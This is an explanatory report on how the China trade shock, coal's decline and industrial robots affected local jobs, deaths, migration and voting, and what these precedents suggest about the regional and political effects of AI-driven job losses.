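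In presidential elections, the more exposed counties had shifted toward the Republican candidate by 0.9 points in 2008 and 1.0 points in 2016. On these estimates, most of the shift came before Donald Trump campaigned against trade with China.

Autor and his co-authors also calculated that if import growth had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency in 2016. They call this a notional exercise. Like the national job totals, it assumes that China had no effect on places with no exposure. It also applies an estimate that is barely distinguishable from zero to states that Trump won by less than one point.

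### Majority-white and other areas

The political response differed with a county's racial makeup. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic white, exposure to import competition helped conservative Republicans. In the other counties, it helped liberal Democrats. By 2016, their chance of winning there had risen by 21.5 percentage points, while that of moderate Democrats had fallen by 21.1 points.

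Donations followed a similar pattern. Liberal donors gave more whether or not white residents were the majority, but conservative donors gave more only where white residents were the majority. The shift toward Fox News was two to three times as large among white households as among other households of the same age.

Republicans gained overall because white residents were the majority in 370 of the 432 districts, and because liberal Democrats mostly replaced moderates from their own party, which added no Democratic seats.

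Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely. The result for liberal Democrats is statistically the stronger of the two, but it comes from only about 60 districts. If both results are right, import exposure moved voters away from the center and toward the party that already had the most support among people like them, rather than consistently left or right.

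### Weaker and opposite results

Yi Che and co-authors measured exposure by the tariff gap that PNTR closed and found that Democrats gained votes in the more exposed counties. Their congressional results are compatible with those of Autor and colleagues, who also estimate a small and uncertain Democratic gain in votes. The two studies conflict on presidential elections, where Che and co-authors find that exposure hurt Republicans.

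Autor and colleagues point out that the other study covers presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, mixes races with and without a sitting president, and reports only one estimate, from a very demanding statistical model. These are reasonable explanations for the disagreement, but they are not direct tests of it. Both methods show job losses, but only one shows a Republican shift in presidential voting.

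James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, also cited in the 2020 paper, found that import competition made U.S. representatives from exposed districts more likely to support protectionist bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Up to 2008, incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely to lose reelection.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues have also become more cautious. Their 2016 draft of *Importing Political Polarization?* reported "strong evidence" that districts exposed to import competition had removed moderates from office. The published version describes the evidence for a political realignment as "strong though not definitive".

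### Brexit and nationalist parties in Europe

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union is easier to interpret than congressional races because every voter had the same two options. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, found more support for Leave in regions that Chinese imports had hit harder. Among regions in the same part of Britain, those with one standard deviation more exposure had almost two percentage points more support for Leave. Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, so an effect of that size could have changed the result, but a comparison between regions cannot show how the country would have voted without Chinese imports.

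Neither the number of immigrants in a region nor the number of recent arrivals predicted greater support for Leave. Colantone and Stanig found a positive link only for immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU.

*Not so far east* reproduces the result for Chinese imports but finds a larger effect for imports from central and eastern Europe. Many recent EU immigrants also came from that region, so voters may have been reacting to immigration as well as lost sales. The study tests whether media coverage and local migrant populations explain the difference, and finds tentative support for the idea that voters distinguish between sources of imports.

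Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, compared regions across 76 elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured the growth in Chinese imports per worker over the two years before each election, using Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for that growth. Voting in more exposed regions shifted to the right, and toward nationalist parties in particular.

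A region at the 75th percentile had about €50 more imports per worker than one at the 25th, and this difference raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points (95% range 0.2 to 1.2). That is not trivial for parties that averaged 5% of the vote, but their share typically differed from that average by about 7 points, ten times the effect. Colantone and Stanig call globalization a "key determinant" of the nationalist revival, which is a stronger claim than this estimate justifies.

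### Why exposure changed votes

Voters seem to have responded to the economic decline of their region, whether or not they lost a job themselves. In survey data on about 60,000 Europeans, Colantone and Stanig found that regional exposure to import competition increased support for the radical right about as much among service workers and public employees as among other voters. Economic losses that did not come from foreign competition had a similar effect. European regions that suffered more in the Great Recession also moved toward anti-establishment parties, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite.

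Some studies have found that voters punish whoever is in office when trade eliminates jobs, but this can't explain why exposed American counties moved toward the Republicans between the 2000 and 2008 presidential elections. The outgoing president was a Democrat in 2000 and a Republican in 2008, so punishment of incumbents should have moved those counties toward the Democrats.

Economic loss also does not explain why European voters turned to the right when left-wing parties were offering more generous welfare states. In *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, Colantone and Stanig (2019) argue that these voters no longer believed the offer. Companies can move their capital to low-tax countries, which makes compensation hard to fund, and politicians who promise it in exchange for free trade can later break the promise. Radical-right parties instead offered protection from imports,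 often combined with lower taxes and an appeal to national pride. Colantone and Stanig conclude that governments' failure to deal with these economic losses was a key factor in the parties' success.

Threats to people's status may also have mattered. Autor and colleagues discuss a theory by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which globalization changes the group that voters identify with. People who used to see politics as a contest between rich and poor begin to see it as one between nationalists and cosmopolitans. Those who lost from trade then want more protection from imports and less redistribution.

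Competition for public money is another possible explanation. Places exposed to import competition collected less tax and had more people in need, so each racial group may have turned to the party it expected to take its side. This theory and the one about identity both fit the split between majority-white and other areas, and Autor and colleagues cannot separate them. But only the theory about identity also predicts the growing support for protectionism.

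Colantone and Stanig argue in *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?* that people hurt by trade turned to politicians who blamed immigrants for problems that had little to do with immigration. Their analysis of a survey taken just before the referendum fits this argument. Exposure to Chinese imports predicted hostility to immigration better than the number of immigrants in a region did.

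Finally, exposure changed who held local jobs. Autor and colleagues found in 2025 that, by 2019, each standard deviation of exposure had lowered the odds that a worker was a native-born white man without a degree by roughly 6%. If such men had held 30 of every 100 local jobs, that drop would have left them with just under 29. Residents who remembered the factories might have resented the change, especially if newcomers held the jobs that replaced factory work.

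The changing workforce is unlikely to have caused the first political shifts, because most of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing came after 2014. By 2008, exposed counties had already moved toward Republicans, and about four-fifths of the gain for Fox News had occurred. The changing workforce could have helped keep voters on the right, but researchers would need to link it to votes to find out.

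### What an AI shock would change

Autor and colleagues suggest that trade probably had unusually strong political effects because its harm was concentrated in particular places and among less-educated men. Technological change has affected wealthy cities with many professionals as well as factory towns. If AI's effects are as diffuse as Autor expects, few voters will see their region falling behind the rest of the country. Voters could still become angry about job losses, but their anger would show up in national election results rather than in comparisons between regions.

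AI automation could also shift votes in a different direction than import competition did. Many urban graduates live in districts that Democrats win easily. If they responded as voters did in the counties without a white majority, they would replace moderate Democrats with liberal ones. The main contests would then be Democratic primaries, and Congress could become more polarized without any seats changing parties. Graduates who saw themselves as losing out to the owners of AI companies might also want more redistribution, which is the opposite of what Gennaioli and Tabellini's theory predicts for people who lose from trade.

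A tariff is an obvious response to a foreign competitor, but it would not stop an American employer from using American software. Voters who blamed AI companies would be more likely to ask for taxes on them, limits on layoffs or a halt to new data centers. Those companies can spend money on elections to oppose such measures, which Chinese exporters legally could not. Urwin (2025) reports in *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* that OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were funding super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to support candidates who oppose strict regulation.

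Voters might not blame the companies responsible for job losses from AI. In Britain, many people affected by Chinese imports came to blame immigrants, and a politician could encourage laid-off programmers to do the same.

Trade exposure increased the share of graduates among local workers, but AI might reduce it. If AI mainly eliminated graduates' jobs, people without degrees would hold a larger share of the remaining jobs, and any resentment would come from a different group.

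### Early signs from the 2026 midterm campaign

Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Seek Signs With Six Months Before Midterm Election Day* (2026) reported a warning that growing anxiety about AI, together with rising prices, could make corporations a target in campaign messages for the November 2026 congressional elections. The warning was about blame falling on companies rather than on a foreign country.

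Anxiety about AI during a campaign is weak evidence of how actual job losses would change votes, because the trade studies measure what happened after factories had closed. Imports from China had been surging for years before exposure affected which party won House seats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so a swing against it would be poor evidence that AI changed votes. And if both parties campaign on the same worry, voters who share it have no particular reason to switch parties.

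Votes in Congress may change before election results do. After the China shock, representatives of exposed districts began supporting protectionist bills years before those districts became more likely to elect Republicans. Researchers could check whether representatives of districts that lose jobs to AI become more likely to support restricting it, whichever party they belong to.

Education will make AI's effect on voting hard to isolate by comparing election results across regions. The places most exposed to AI have many graduates, and less-educated white voters were moving toward Republicans long before AI threatened jobs. Researchers could therefore attribute to AI a shift toward Democrats that education explains. A survey experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe the same layoffs to randomly chosen groups of voters, give each group a different cause (a foreign competitor,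 an AI company or the employer's own decision), and compare the policies and candidates each group supports.

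## Whether coal decline and industrial robots did similar harm

Coal's decline and the spread of industrial robots also lowered employment for years in the American places they affected most. Since shocks other than imports can cause lasting local job loss, an AI shock plausibly could too. The other effects of the China shock were less consistent across these shocks. For example, robots slowed local population growth, while Chinese imports did not. In Germany, robots caused no overall loss of jobs.

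Autor and colleagues cite research by Charles and co-authors, who found that commuting zones that lost more manufacturing jobs after 2000 had larger falls in employment rates and wages up to 2017. The research combines job losses from imports, machines and all other causes. But it can't show whether the harm comes from losing work in general or factory work in particular. Coal mining is a useful comparison because it is a different industry that declined earlier.

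### Coal towns after 1980

American coal mines employed 263,600 people in 1979 and 80,400 in 2000. Coal prices fell for much of that time and demand for energy changed, but the job losses were also partly due to automation, since new technology let mines produce coal with fewer workers.

Autor and colleagues measured each zone's exposure by multiplying coal's share of local jobs in 1980 by the fall in coal employment across all other states. Only 258 of the 722 zones had any coal jobs. Exposure was almost zero in the median zone and 0.83 percentage points of local employment per decade at the 95th percentile.

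By 2006, the employment rate had fallen by 0.32 points more in a zone at the 95th percentile than in the median zone. The gap lasted until 2019, though by then the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a full recovery. Average pay was still about 0.9% lower in 2019, and that estimate is clearer. Population hardly responded for two decades. A relative decline of roughly 1% to 2% became statistically clear only after 2016, more than 35 years after mining jobs began to decline.

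Coal's decline followed a pattern similar to the China shock, but its average effect was far smaller. Chinese imports lowered the average zone's employment rate by an estimated 1.55 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. Coal's decline lowered it by an estimated 0.04 points per decade, or less than 0.2 points over the whole period from 1980. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how few zones produced coal.

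The places most dependent on coal fared much worse than that average. The standard deviation of coal exposure was 1.25, well above the 95th percentile, so a few zones must have had several times that percentile's exposure. If the 2006 estimate holds for them, a zone with an exposure of 4 lost about 1.6 points of employment, as much as the average zone lost to Chinese imports. Coal's decline had a small national effect because few Americans lived near mines, but it may have hurt mining towns at least as much as imports hurt furniture towns.

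The starting date complicates the comparison with robots because part of the measured decline in coal employment reversed an earlier boom. Coal employment nearly doubled during the energy boom of the 1970s, and by 1990 it was close to its 1969 level again. This makes the slow fall in population more surprising, because people who had recently come for mining jobs should have been among the most willing to leave.

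Coal exposure and exposure to Chinese imports are almost uncorrelated across zones, so the two sets of results do not come from the same struggling places. Autor and colleagues also found that areas hit harder by the Great Recession still had lower employment rates ten years after it officially ended. Local employment seems to recover slowly from many kinds of shock.

### What robots did to jobs and pay

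Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI because companies adopted them to do work their own employees had been doing. They are programmable machines that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. The number in use in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, an increase of about one robot per 1,000 workers. Carmakers had 38% of them.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) begins with a model in which robots displace people from particular tasks but also lower costs, which lets firms sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. The more a robot saves compared with the worker it replaces, the larger this second effect is. Theory can't determine which effect is larger, so the paper estimates the net effect on employment by comparing commuting zones.

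Their measure of exposure works like the one for imports. For a place i,

Robot exposureᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × (ΔRⱼ − gⱼRⱼ) ÷ Lⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is industry j's share of local jobs, Rⱼ is the number of robots the industry had at the start, ΔRⱼ is the increase, gⱼ is the growth of its output and Lⱼ is its workforce in thousands. The term gⱼRⱼ removes the robots that an industry would have bought simply to expand. If an industry starts with 5 robots per 1,000 workers and grows by 20%, it needs one more at unchanged methods. If it actually adds 11, then 10 count as automation, and a place with a fifth of its jobs in that industry has an exposure of 2.

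Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted robot adoption from its spread in European countries that were ahead in robotics, to exclude causes specific to the United States. They estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77% between 1990 and 2007, relative to a zone with no exposure. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including jobs in shops and services that lost customers. About three-quarters of the people left without work stopped looking for it, the same proportion as after the China shock.

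Other regions gained from cheaper goods and the profits, so the estimated national loss is smaller, at 0.2 points of employment and about 3.3 jobs per robot. O'Brien's *Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets* (2023) puts the total loss at 400,000 to 750,000 jobs, including service jobs. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 million jobs in manufacturing alone between 1990 and 2007. Industrial robots alone therefore can't support Heckman and Fang's claim that automation caused most of the factory job losses. Other machinery would also have to have eliminated many jobs, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effect on employment from other kinds of capital investment.

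The weakest part of the robot evidence is its dependence on the car industry, whose share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure. The data distinguish only 19 industries, compared with 397 in the first China shock study. Other problems that American carmakers had in those years could therefore be mistaken for an effect of robots. To check this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects separately and found a loss of 0.46 points per unit of exposure in the car industry and 0.37 points in all other industries. They also found that the exposed zones had not been falling behind other zones between 1970 and 1990. These results reduce the concern but don't remove it entirely.

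These results weaken one of Autor's reasons for expecting AI to be different. He argues that AI will make firms more productive without wiping out industries. Robots did this too, and output grew by 2% to 4% a year in the manufacturing industries that installed the most robots, but employment fell in the places that depended on those industries. Wage income fell in exposed zones and other income did not rise, probably because many of the firms' owners lived elsewhere.

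Robots have not had this effect everywhere. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that German regions with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to offset the loss. Existing factory workers often moved to new tasks at the same plant, and the harm fell mostly on young people entering the labor market. Across countries, Graetz and Michaels (discussed in Acemoglu and Restrepo) found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Whether AI reduces total employment in a region may therefore depend as much on employers as on the technology.

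### Why robots slowed population growth

In *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, Faber, Sarto and Tabellini estimated the effects of robots and Chinese imports together, using the same 722 zones from 1990 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to imports reduced manufacturing employment by 5.4% per decade, compared with 1.4% for robots. Yet only robots slowed the growth of the working-age population, by 0.56 percentage points per decade against average growth of 9.3%. This was because fewer people moved in, about four fewer of working age for each robot, and not because more residents left.

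The explanation is that robots also reduced employment outside the factories, in business services, professional services, retail and construction, whereas Chinese imports left employment there unchanged or raised it. Many of those jobs would have gone to educated newcomers, who move more readily than other workers. When robots reduced employment by 1% among people with at least some college education, that group's local population fell by 0.60%. The same reduction among everyone else lowered their local population by 0.27%. Population growth slowed only in zones near others with many educated residents who might otherwise have moved in.

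Faber and his co-authors use a model to explain why imports and robots affected other industries so differently. A firm that saves a lot by using foreign inputs can expand and buy more services, which offsets the lost spending of the people it laid off. If robots save the firm much less, the offset is smaller. In the model, differences in savings within the range of existing estimates could account for the whole gap in migration. By this logic, for the same number of layoffs, AI that is only slightly cheaper than the staff it replaces would do more damage to the surrounding economy than AI that is much cheaper.

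The size of the migration effect is uncertain. Acemoglu and Restrepo found population losses in only some of their estimates. Faber and his co-authors attribute the difference mainly to their own use of full population counts and more flexible controls, but their estimate halves once they account for population trends before 1990. Places that adopted robots, many in the Midwest, had already been growing slowly. Local employment and wages stayed low even though fewer people moved in.

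### Deaths where robots spread

In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) used the same measure of robot exposure to study death rates. They found that automation between 1993 and 2007 raised total mortality among both men and women aged 45 to 54. Deaths from drug overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease increased, though the pattern varied with age and sex.

Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and 4 more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The average increase in O'Brien's data was about two robots per 1,000 workers, which implies roughly 16 more deaths per 100,000 men of that age.

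The rise in overdoses matches the trade evidence, while the rise in suicides matches the NAFTA results but not the later estimates for PNTR. Industries that adopted robots kept growing, so the deaths can't all have come from the collapse of a town's main industry. But *Death by Robots?* concerns the loss of factory work, so it doesn't show whether losing an office job would be as dangerous. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* reports that another study by Charles and co-authors found more opioid deaths between 2000 and 2016 where manufacturing's share of jobs had fallen, but that study has the same limitation.

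Overdose deaths rose more with automation in areas where doctors prescribed more opioids per person, which supports the view that job loss and drug supply combined to raise deaths. O'Brien also reports smaller effects on overdoses and suicides in states with more generous Medicaid programs, and smaller effects on suicide where unemployment benefits or the minimum wage were higher. These comparisons are only suggestive, because states that differ in these policies also differ in income, politics and much else. A lower minimum wage doesn't seem to have helped places adjust to imports either. A study cited by Autor and colleagues found that the effects of trade exposure were no less severe in states with lower minimum wages.

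### Robots and the radical right

Comparing regions is a poor way to study the politics of automation, because a new machine can help an engineer and displace an assembler in the same town. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore measured individual voters' exposure in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

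A voter's current job is a misleading guide to their exposure to robots, since robots may be why someone who would once have been a welder is now a shop assistant. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations a person with given characteristics would probably have held before automation. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do the work in those occupations and how fast robots were spreading in the voter's country. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for their views on immigration, fears about status, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalization.

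Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from automation tend to vote like people who lose from trade. He was more hopeful about automation than about trade, because firms that adopt robots are successful and produce wealth that governments could tax and redistribute. In the American income data, little of that wealth reached the exposed places, so such a tax would probably have to be national.

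Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political Machinery* that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in US areas with greater exposure to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen Hillary Clinton if exposure had not risen in the preceding years. Autor and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Chinese imports. Trump's margins in those states were so small that many factors could each have decided the result, so both calculations could be right, but neither is good evidence of a large political effect.

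### Trade, coal and robots compared

The table sets the main findings side by side. Autor and colleagues did not examine deaths or votes in their coal comparison.

| Outcome | Chinese imports | Coal's decline | Industrial robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Lower employment rate, probably still in 2019. Effects outside manufacturing vary between studies. | Lower employment rate for at least 26 years, with a small average effect | Lower employment rate, with losses in services too. No overall loss in Germany. |
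| Migration | No exodus. Studies disagree on whether population rose or fell. | Little change for two decades, then a small decline | Slower population growth because fewer people arrived |
| Deaths | More overdoses. Evidence on suicide is mixed. | Not examined | More deaths from overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease |
| Votes | More radical-right support in Europe. Mixed results in the United States. | Not examined | More radical-right support in Europe and more votes for Trump |

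In all three American cases, employment rates fell and people did not leave rapidly in large numbers. Overdose deaths rose after both import competition and the adoption of robots, and in Europe voters shifted toward the radical right after both. These effects can evidently occur without foreign competition.

These shocks did not consistently damage other local industries or reduce the number of people moving in. Lasting local job loss does not always raise mortality either. The Great Recession left employment low in the worst-affected places, yet death rates fell overall. A forecast that AI would lower employment in heavily affected regions therefore has broader support than a forecast of more deaths or population loss.

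### From factory robots to office software

Robots directly replaced workers mostly in assembly and other routine manual jobs. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* found that robots reduced employment about as much among people with some college education as among people with none, but most of the job losses among those with some college were outside manufacturing. An accountant in a car town could lose clients when the plant automated, but robots did not make accounting skills themselves less valuable, whereas AI might.

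Computers and software resemble AI more closely than welding robots do, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effect of investment in information technology on local employment or wages. That may be because software mostly helped office workers do their jobs. But if it eliminated clerical work at a similar rate everywhere, as Autor's remark about the missing "clerical capital" suggests, a comparison between zones would not have shown the loss, so the result is less reassuring about AI than it first appears.

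About two-thirds of what a firm spends on robots goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain them. But a company that replaces office staff with AI may pay a supplier in another state and create hardly any local work.

Research that follows occupations instead of places could better reflect the situation of office workers. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Explores How Automation Could Affect Worker Health and Mortality* describes research in which people in highly routine occupations had more long-term unemployment, disability and early death. They may have been poorer or less healthy to begin with, so routine work may not be the cause. A stronger test would compare workers in the same occupation, with similar health and earnings, whose employers adopted AI at different times.

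## Which places and workers AI exposes

AI exposure varies much less across American regions than exposure to Chinese imports did, and the most exposed workers tend to be well educated and well paid. Both facts support the Economic Innovation Group's view that regions would absorb an AI shock more easily than they did the import shock. But most maps of AI exposure use one set of scores from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and employers may adopt AI less evenly than the scores suggest. Regional averages also don't show the clerks and call-center staff who would struggle to find other work.

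### From tasks to regions

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, using a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if an ordinary chatbot could do this, 0.5 if doing so would require additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise.

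An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. Suppose an occupation has ten core tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for three of them (scored 1 each), four more would need extra software (0.5 each), and AI would save little time on the other three (0 each). The occupation's score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. The score is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one.

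Researchers then average these scores over a place's jobs. The AI exposure of a place i is

AI exposureᵢ = Σₒ sᵢₒ × Aₒ

where sᵢₒ is occupation o's share of local jobs and Aₒ is its score. The formula has the same form as the one for trade exposure, with occupations in place of industries, but it gives much flatter results.

Suppose 20% of the jobs in one town are clerical and score 0.6 for AI exposure, while all its other jobs score 0.25. The town's exposure is 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.32. In a second town, only 10% of jobs are clerical, so its exposure is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.285. The first town's clerical share is twice as large, but its exposure is only 12% higher. If the clerical jobs were instead furniture jobs facing a 30-point rise in import penetration, and no other local industry competed with China, the towns' trade exposures would be 6 points and 3 points.

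The difference arises because the other jobs add to measured exposure in the AI calculation but not in the trade calculation. According to the Economic Innovation Group, 82% of American workers were in industries with no measured rise in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. No comparable group is unexposed to AI. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), average exposure by industry ranges from 0.24 in hotels and restaurants to 0.58 in finance and insurance, with manufacturing at 0.45.

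Estimates for actual places also show little variation in exposure. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* applies the 2023 scores to American counties and cities. Brookings estimates that AI could change at least half of the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. The share is 35% for metropolitan areas and 30% for the rest of the country. Within California, it ranges from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, to 26.7% in rural Mono County.

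The pattern of AI exposure is close to the reverse of the pattern for older kinds of automation, which mostly affected small towns in the South and the industrial Midwest. Robots still follow the older pattern. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that exposure to robotics falls as pay and required education rise, while AI exposure rises with both. Factory towns may therefore avoid the worst of an AI shock to office work but still lose jobs to better robots.

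### The Economic Innovation Group's comparison

To compare the two shocks, the Economic Innovation Group had to decide who counts as highly exposed. For trade, it chose workers in industries where Chinese imports rose by at least 15% of the industry's output. They numbered about 6 million, roughly a third of all manufacturing workers. For AI, the group tried several cutoffs, because nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must be able to do before the job is in danger.

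| | Chinese imports | AI, broadest definition | AI, narrowest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Imports up by at least 15% of industry output | AI could do at least half of tasks | AI could do at least 90% of tasks |
| Share of all workers | About 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
| High school diploma or less | About 60% | 17% | Under a third of the share with an advanced degree |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% | At least three times the share with a high school diploma or less |
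| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two-thirds |

The education gap exists partly because Americans had more schooling by the 2020s than in the early 1990s. But it remains when the researchers compare each set of workers with the workforce of its own time. Workers exposed to Chinese imports were 10.4 percentage points more likely than average to have no more than a high school diploma. Workers highly exposed to AI are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely than average, depending on the cutoff for high exposure.

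These percentages describe the typical exposed worker and can mislead about how many less-educated workers are exposed. On the broadest definition, 17% of the AI-exposed group has a high school education or less, which is 4.6% of the whole workforce. Chinese imports exposed 5% of the workforce, and about 60% of that group had a high school education or less, which is about 3% of the workforce. The number of less-educated workers highly exposed to AI may therefore be larger than the number ever highly exposed to Chinese imports.

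Trade exposure was far more concentrated in a few places than AI exposure is. The ten commuting zones most exposed to imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, the next 40 had 3.2 times and the next 50 had 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. Zones heavily exposed to AI have far more college graduates than average, while the zones most exposed to imports had slightly fewer.

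### What concentration does to local job losses

These ratios greatly affect how severe a given national job loss would be in the worst-affected places. Suppose each zone loses jobs in proportion to its exposure, and the average zone's loss equals the national loss.

| Scenario | National loss | Loss in the ten most exposed zones |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated like Chinese imports | 2% | 2 × 5.8 = 11.6% |
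| Spread like AI exposure | 2% | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4% |
| Spread like AI exposure, but larger | 9.7% | 9.7 × 1.2 = 11.6% |

Most cities could recover from a 2.4% job loss in a few good years, while an 11.6% loss would be a local depression. For AI to cause an 11.6% loss in the ten zones most exposed to it, the country would have to lose 9.7% of its jobs, and the average zone would then be almost as badly off as those ten.

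Some projections reach that scale. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), the study behind Chakravorti's forecast, covers 151 million jobs, 9.7% of which would be 14.6 million. In its fastest adoption scenario, AI eliminates 19.5 million jobs. Evenly spread exposure across regions is much less reassuring if the total shock is large than if it is small.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on job losses being proportional to exposure. If AI eliminated half of the clerical jobs and no others in the example of the two towns, the first town would lose 10% of its jobs and the second would lose 5%, although their exposures differ by only 12%. If jobs disappear only once AI can do most of their tasks, low scores in other occupations add to measured exposure without adding to losses, so exposure varies less between places than job losses would.

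Digital Planet assumes something closer to this. It projects that AI will eliminate 18.3% of jobs in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, but only 0.6% in hotels and restaurants. That is a thirtyfold difference, while the two sectors' average exposure scores differ by a factor of only 2.3. The projected regional differences are still modest. San Jose's projected loss of 9.9% is 1.6 times the national rate, and the highest projected loss for any state or district, 11.3% in Washington, DC, is less than twice that rate.

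With San Jose's ratio instead of 1.2, the most exposed city would lose 11.6% of its jobs if the country lost about 7%. That national loss is still more than three times the loss needed under the trade pattern. The claim that AI would be less geographically concentrated than the China shock therefore holds even if exposure translates into job losses much less evenly, but the size of the difference depends on how uneven that translation is.

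### How well the 2023 scores have aged

Ozimek agreed on The New Bazaar that measuring AI exposure is "definitely guesswork". He likes the 2023 scores because they cover what AI could do in future as well as what it did at the time. But the raters based their predictions on the AI of early 2023. Most of them also knew a lot about language models but little about the occupations they were judging, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

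AI agents have since become able to complete whole projects. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, discuss the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance assignments. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the assignments acceptably. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. A score based only on whether a chatbot saves time on separate tasks could miss much of that change.

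Replacing the old exposure scores takes more than rerunning them with a newer model. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which Yin and co-authors gave three recent models the 2023 instructions and found that average exposure differed between them by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. With different instructions, scores from different models can agree much more closely. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three newer models gave occupations average scores between 29 and 33 out of 100.

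That study's scores have a correlation above 0.9 with those from 2023, but only about 0.4 when tasks that require physical work are excluded. Accountants score as more exposed than roofers in both sets, but the two sets often differ on which kinds of office work are most exposed. The old map is therefore fairly reliable for contrasting San Jose with a rural county, but not for ranking San Jose against Boston or Washington.

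An individual occupation's exposure score can change a lot when its tasks are rescored. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available models rescore every task, using recent news and research and a description of a modern AI agent. They then weighted the models' answers to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

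The total changed less, falling from 36.2 million workers (27.7%) in occupations with exposure above 0.5 under the old scores to 30.1 million (23.0%) under the new ones. The half credit for tasks that need extra software creates much more uncertainty. Under the old scores, the number of workers above 0.5 ranges from 5.5 million if such tasks get no credit to 74.1 million, more than half of the workforce, if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues point out that data cannot settle how much credit is right, because it is a judgment about how much unrealized potential to count as exposure today.

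Their results also suggest that exposure is more concentrated among well-paid workers than the old scores imply. Average exposure in the best-paid fifth of workers was 2.8 times that in the worst-paid fifth under the old scores and 4.9 times under the new ones. The gap is even wider for the share of workers with exposure scores above 0.5, which is 38.4% in the best-paid fifth and 0.5% in the worst-paid under the new scores. Since well-paid jobs cluster in certain cities, a map based on the new scores would probably show larger regional differences than one based on the old scores.

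Part of that shift reflects who uses Claude. Without the weighting toward Claude use, the ratio between the best-paid and worst-paid fifths falls from 4.9 to 3.9. The weighting also gives about half the influence to the single model that rated tasks most cautiously. For both reasons, the direction of the shift is more believable than its size.

### Where employers are adopting AI

A city can have many exposed jobs but few employers who use AI. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites research that found a correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its use of AI. Exposure therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in use across occupations.

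Adoption also looks more concentrated than exposure. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that generative AI accounts for a distinctly larger share of hiring in San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle than in other large American cities. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people use Claude more in states with more computer and mathematical workers. Use was still concentrated, but noticeably less so than in the company's previous report, so the early lead of a few places may not last.

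*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that in all 35 European countries it covers, workers in more exposed occupations are more likely to use AI. But the strength of this relationship varies about ninefold. It is very weak in Romania and Portugal and strongest in Norway. Two regions in different countries could therefore be affected by AI at quite different times, even if they have the same mix of occupations.

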